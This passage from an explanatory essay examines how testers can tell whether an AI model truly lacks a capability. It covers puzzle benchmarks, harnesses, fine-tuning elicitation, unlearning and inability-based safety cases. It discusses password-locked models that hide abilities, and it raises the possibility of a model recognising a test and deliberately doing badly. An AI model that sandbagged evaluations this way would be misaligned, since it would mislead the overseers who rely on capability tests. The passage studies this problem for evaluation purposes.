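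Two other results seemed to show that the models had reached a limit. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models also still failed at about the same size when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping in the prompt.

### What the critics found

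*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues had also tested six pairs and more. A model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases, and replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, including on puzzles that can be solved.

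Lawsen also argued that the models had too few tokens to write out the full solutions. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short even when they had room, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain why, with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around the fortieth of 255.

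Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials to give firm figures. The models could evidently produce the method, but the program appears in many textbooks, so this is weak evidence that they could have worked it out themselves. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they defend their ban on tools, comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The comparison also counts against their own conclusion, because a slip on the ninth page doesn't show that a student cannot integrate.

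### How small errors could look like a collapse

A model is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the errors. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, and it failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18.2 per cent of the time with ordinary sampling. They concluded that randomness did not cause the errors. But without randomness a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so many runs of one puzzle amount to little more than one attempt, and a model that succeeds 18 per cent of the time will usually fail a single attempt. Removing the randomness also doesn't prevent mistakes in the model's own calculations.

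Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a formula for how such mistakes build up. They assume that the numbers inside a model are always slightly off, that these errors accumulate over a task of length c, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. The accuracy then depends on a noise rate r and on the number q of directions in which the model can go wrong:

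accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, and γ is the part of it that comes from integrating only up to a given point. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at length 10, 92 per cent at length 20, 46 per cent at length 40 and 14 per cent at length 80. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, so adding three disks could reduce a model's accuracy from near-perfect to very poor without any change in how the model works.

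The formula fitted the accuracy of three models on most of the tasks Raju and Netrapalli tried, but failed completely on one. It also does not obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100).

### What later experiments left standing

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

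The River Crossing tests used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs, so Claude's failure there was not a limit of reasoning models in general. Gemini also took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but this requires hardly any planning, because the boat can take two pairs over, bring one pair back, and repeat, for a total of 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works.

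Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got through the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each prompt asked for a single move from the current position, and the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right move with probability p, and all its mistakes are the same wrong move, the right one wins with probability

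1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes lets through about one wrong move in a million, so the system would have about a one in three chance of finishing without a mistake. A lead of four votes would raise that to about 99 per cent. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough for this.

Voting helps only if the model is right more often than it is wrong on every move. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the best strategy for Checkers Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models write out eight moves at a time whenever their votes disagreed, and combined predictions that began from neighbouring positions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's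 success rate rose from 0 to 76 per cent, and with 17, GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 80 per cent. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so the puzzle alone did not explain the difficulty.

Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in reasoning models from 2025. The models made mistakes when they wrote out long solutions in one go, well before they ran out of space, even when told the method. This matters to anyone who wants a model to do a long job without supervision. It does not show that the models were unable to reason, or even that nobody could get them to write out a longer solution.

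### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players have to discover. People can solve all of the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

A harness is the code around a model that builds its prompts, keeps track of what has happened, and calls any tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, which is the text the model receives at each step.

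Both scores measure the model together with other software, because a language model needs another program to show it the board and carry out its moves. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do, because on Harding and Sharadin's account a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under one set of background conditions.

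This assumes that the harness did not supply the answers. If it only kept the record of the game in order, the model still solved the games itself, but if it contained hints about them, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote it. A tester could check by giving the same harness to a much weaker model. If that model also scored close to 100 per cent, the harness would account for most of the result.

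Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that Astra lacked an ability that the games require. The higher score suggests that it mostly needed a better way to keep track of the games. An evaluator who reports a failure therefore has to describe the test conditions as well as the model. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the details to specify include the system's exact version, how the evaluator had access to it, its settings and tools, and how many tokens or queries it could use.

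### Checking the task, the grading and the format

A tester who suspects that a system lacks a capacity should first check that the task is possible. She can have a person or an ordinary program solve each problem, then run the solution through the grader. This would have caught the impossible boat crossings, and it also catches graders that reject correct answers.

A tester should also compare the instructions with the grading. In Blocks World, the prompt required the fewest possible moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the fewest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have used tokens looking for the shortest solution when any valid one would have passed.

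Even a fair task may not measure the capacity it is meant to test. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a common argument against crediting models with mental capacities. It holds that a model with a given capacity would do well on every task for which that capacity is enough, so a model that fails one of these tasks probably lacks the capacity. They reply that this argument works only if nothing else explains the failure equally well.

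For example, language models have had difficulty counting the r's in "strawberry". This may be because the model receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to the letters, rather than because it cannot count. A tester could type the word with spaces between the letters. If the model then counted correctly, the problem would have been the way it received the word.

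The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary task demands, meaning things a task requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. They argued in 2024 that people allow for these demands in humans but often forget to with machines. For example, nobody would conclude that a woman cannot do arithmetic just because she failed an arithmetic exam in a language she does not speak.

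In the same year, the psychologists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank measured how much such demands affect language models. In one comparison, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models did better with less demanding methods, such as the second, and the difference was greatest for the smallest models. A small model may therefore know more grammar than its answers suggest. But an easier format can also test a weaker ability, such as recognising an answer rather than producing one.

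### Supplying the missing steps

If the system still fails, the tester can offer cues, starting with the weakest, and allow more attempts, since pass@k can be high even when single attempts usually fail. If the system then succeeds after a very weak cue or a few more attempts, she can reject the claim that it was unable to do the task. Letting the system use tools can show which part of the task was the obstacle, as Lawsen's request for a program did.

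She can also supply the answers to earlier steps. Suppose a model puts photographs of an event in the wrong order. It may be bad at judging order in time, or it may only have misjudged where the camera stood. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, divided ten tasks with pictures and videos into 46 smaller ones and tested 12 models under three conditions:

- Natural capability (NC) is a model's accuracy on a step without help.
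- Intrinsic capability (IC) is its accuracy when the prompt contains the correct answers to the earlier steps it depends on.
- Resilience capability (RC) is its accuracy when the prompt contains wrong answers to those steps.

| Kind of step | NC | IC | Share of errors that correct earlier answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about half |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
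| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

When the models had the right information to reason from, they did better on the cognitive steps, which involve higher-level reasoning, than on the spatial and temporal ones. Someone who looked only at the first column would think they were worst at the cognitive steps.

Hu and colleagues also measure how much each earlier step matters. A step's S-Score is the share of failures that disappear when the tester supplies the answer to that step alone. In one task, supplying a single answer cut failures from 73 to 35 per cent, so the S-Score was 38/73, or about 0.52. For the N-Score, the tester supplies every earlier answer, then takes one away and measures the share of successes that disappear. Supplying the most useful step alone gave 84 per cent of the improvement from supplying them all. The models rarely did worst at this step, so a tester cannot find it just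 by looking for the lowest score.

On the cognitive steps, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong earlier answers than with none. A wrong answer does not contain the missing information, so perhaps it worked as a cue to what the model needed to find out. Some of the improvement from correct answers may have the same cause. To separate the effect of the information from that of the cue, a tester has to compare correct answers with wrong ones as well as with no answers.

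A model that fails even when given every listed step may still be missing a step that nobody listed. The tester can also give too much help. If the task is to add up the dice in a picture and she tells the model the number on each die, its success shows only that it can add.

### Did fine-tuning reveal the capacity or teach it?

Prompts may not get the best performance out of a model, so a tester can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, usually on examples of the task. Failure after careful fine-tuning is better evidence of inability than failure with prompts alone. If the model succeeds, the tester has the same problem as the experimenter who gave a hint, because the examples may have taught the model what to do.

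In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models they knew had the ability. They had trained the models to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password. It could also restore hidden abilities that the examples did not cover, and the examples are very unlikely to have taught those.

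In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues tested models that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. For one leading method, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities. Those examples cannot have taught a model much about making weapons, so the unlearning must have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Unlearning can also be used to test whether models can have ideas of their own. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes a small model that was made to unlearn Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding the shortest route through a network. In its third attempt, the model considered always going next to the place with the smallest distance so far, which is the algorithm's central idea. It then wrote that this was the same as Prim's algorithm, which solves a different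 problem. The model may have reinvented the idea, or the unlearning may have left a trace of it.

In that experiment, models that got no feedback from a checker wrote shorter answers with fewer ideas in later rounds, and in extreme cases gave up. Their later failures are therefore weaker evidence of inability than failures in the same number of fresh attempts would be.

A more reliable way to make a model ignorant of a subject is to leave the subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which was more than ten times better than existing methods of removing the knowledge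 after training.

To judge whether fine-tuning revealed a capacity or taught it, a tester could fine-tune two models on the same examples, one of them trained without the relevant knowledge. If the examples helped only the model that had the knowledge, they probably revealed a capacity it already had. If they helped both models equally, they may have taught the capacity. This comparison is possible with language models, though not with the candle problem, but training a large model from scratch just for this purpose would be very expensive.

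A model may not need to have learned a fact if it can look it up. O'Brien's models, trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and a search tool would put it there. Filtering is likely to work better for facts than for general skills, because a developer can remove the papers about a particular virus but not everything that helps a model reason about biology.

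### Arguing that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm

A developer who wants to release a model may make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four approaches. The simplest is to argue that the model could not do serious harm even if someone tried to make it. The others rely on control measures, the system's trustworthiness, or the advice of other AI systems.

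Arthur Goemans and colleagues worked out a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in 2024. The developer lists the ways in which a model could help attackers, chooses test tasks to represent them, and reasons from the model's results. A simplified version might go:

1. The model could make cyberattacks much more dangerous only in the ways that the developer has listed.
2. To help in any of those ways, it would have to be able to do at least one of the test tasks.
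3. It did none of the test tasks during testing.
4. If it could do any of them, by any method that attackers are likely to use, the testers would have seen it succeed. (This is the weakest step.)
5. Therefore the model cannot make cyberattacks much more dangerous.

Steps 1 and 2 may also be false, since attackers may think of something the developer did not. But outside experts can read the list and point out what is missing. Step 4 covers methods that nobody has tried yet. A new harness, a voting scheme or a few training examples might turn a failure into a success. Attackers may have years to find such a method, much longer than the weeks that testers often have.

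Testers can support step 4 by showing that the model fails by a wide margin. If it cannot do much easier tasks, even after fine-tuning and with most of the steps supplied, a better prompt is unlikely to make it succeed at the original task. Someone could also check the testers' methods by including a model that shows a capacity only when given a password, and seeing whether the testers find that capacity. Step 4 would also be false if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

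Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely less on inability as models become more powerful. When a developer cannot support step 4 well enough, it often says that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, which does not mean that the model has it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make weapons such as biological ones, although it had not established this.

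OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concerns a more recent case. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the highest level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. On 1 September it classified Astra at that level. OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the ability to finding it in a few weeks, but developers may also take precautions against an ability that a model turns out not to have.

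Outsiders learn little from the phrase "cannot rule out" unless the developer also reports which tasks the model did, which it failed, and how hard the testers tried. A developer might use the phrase about a model that failed every task in one afternoon of testing, or about one that succeeded at nearly all of them.
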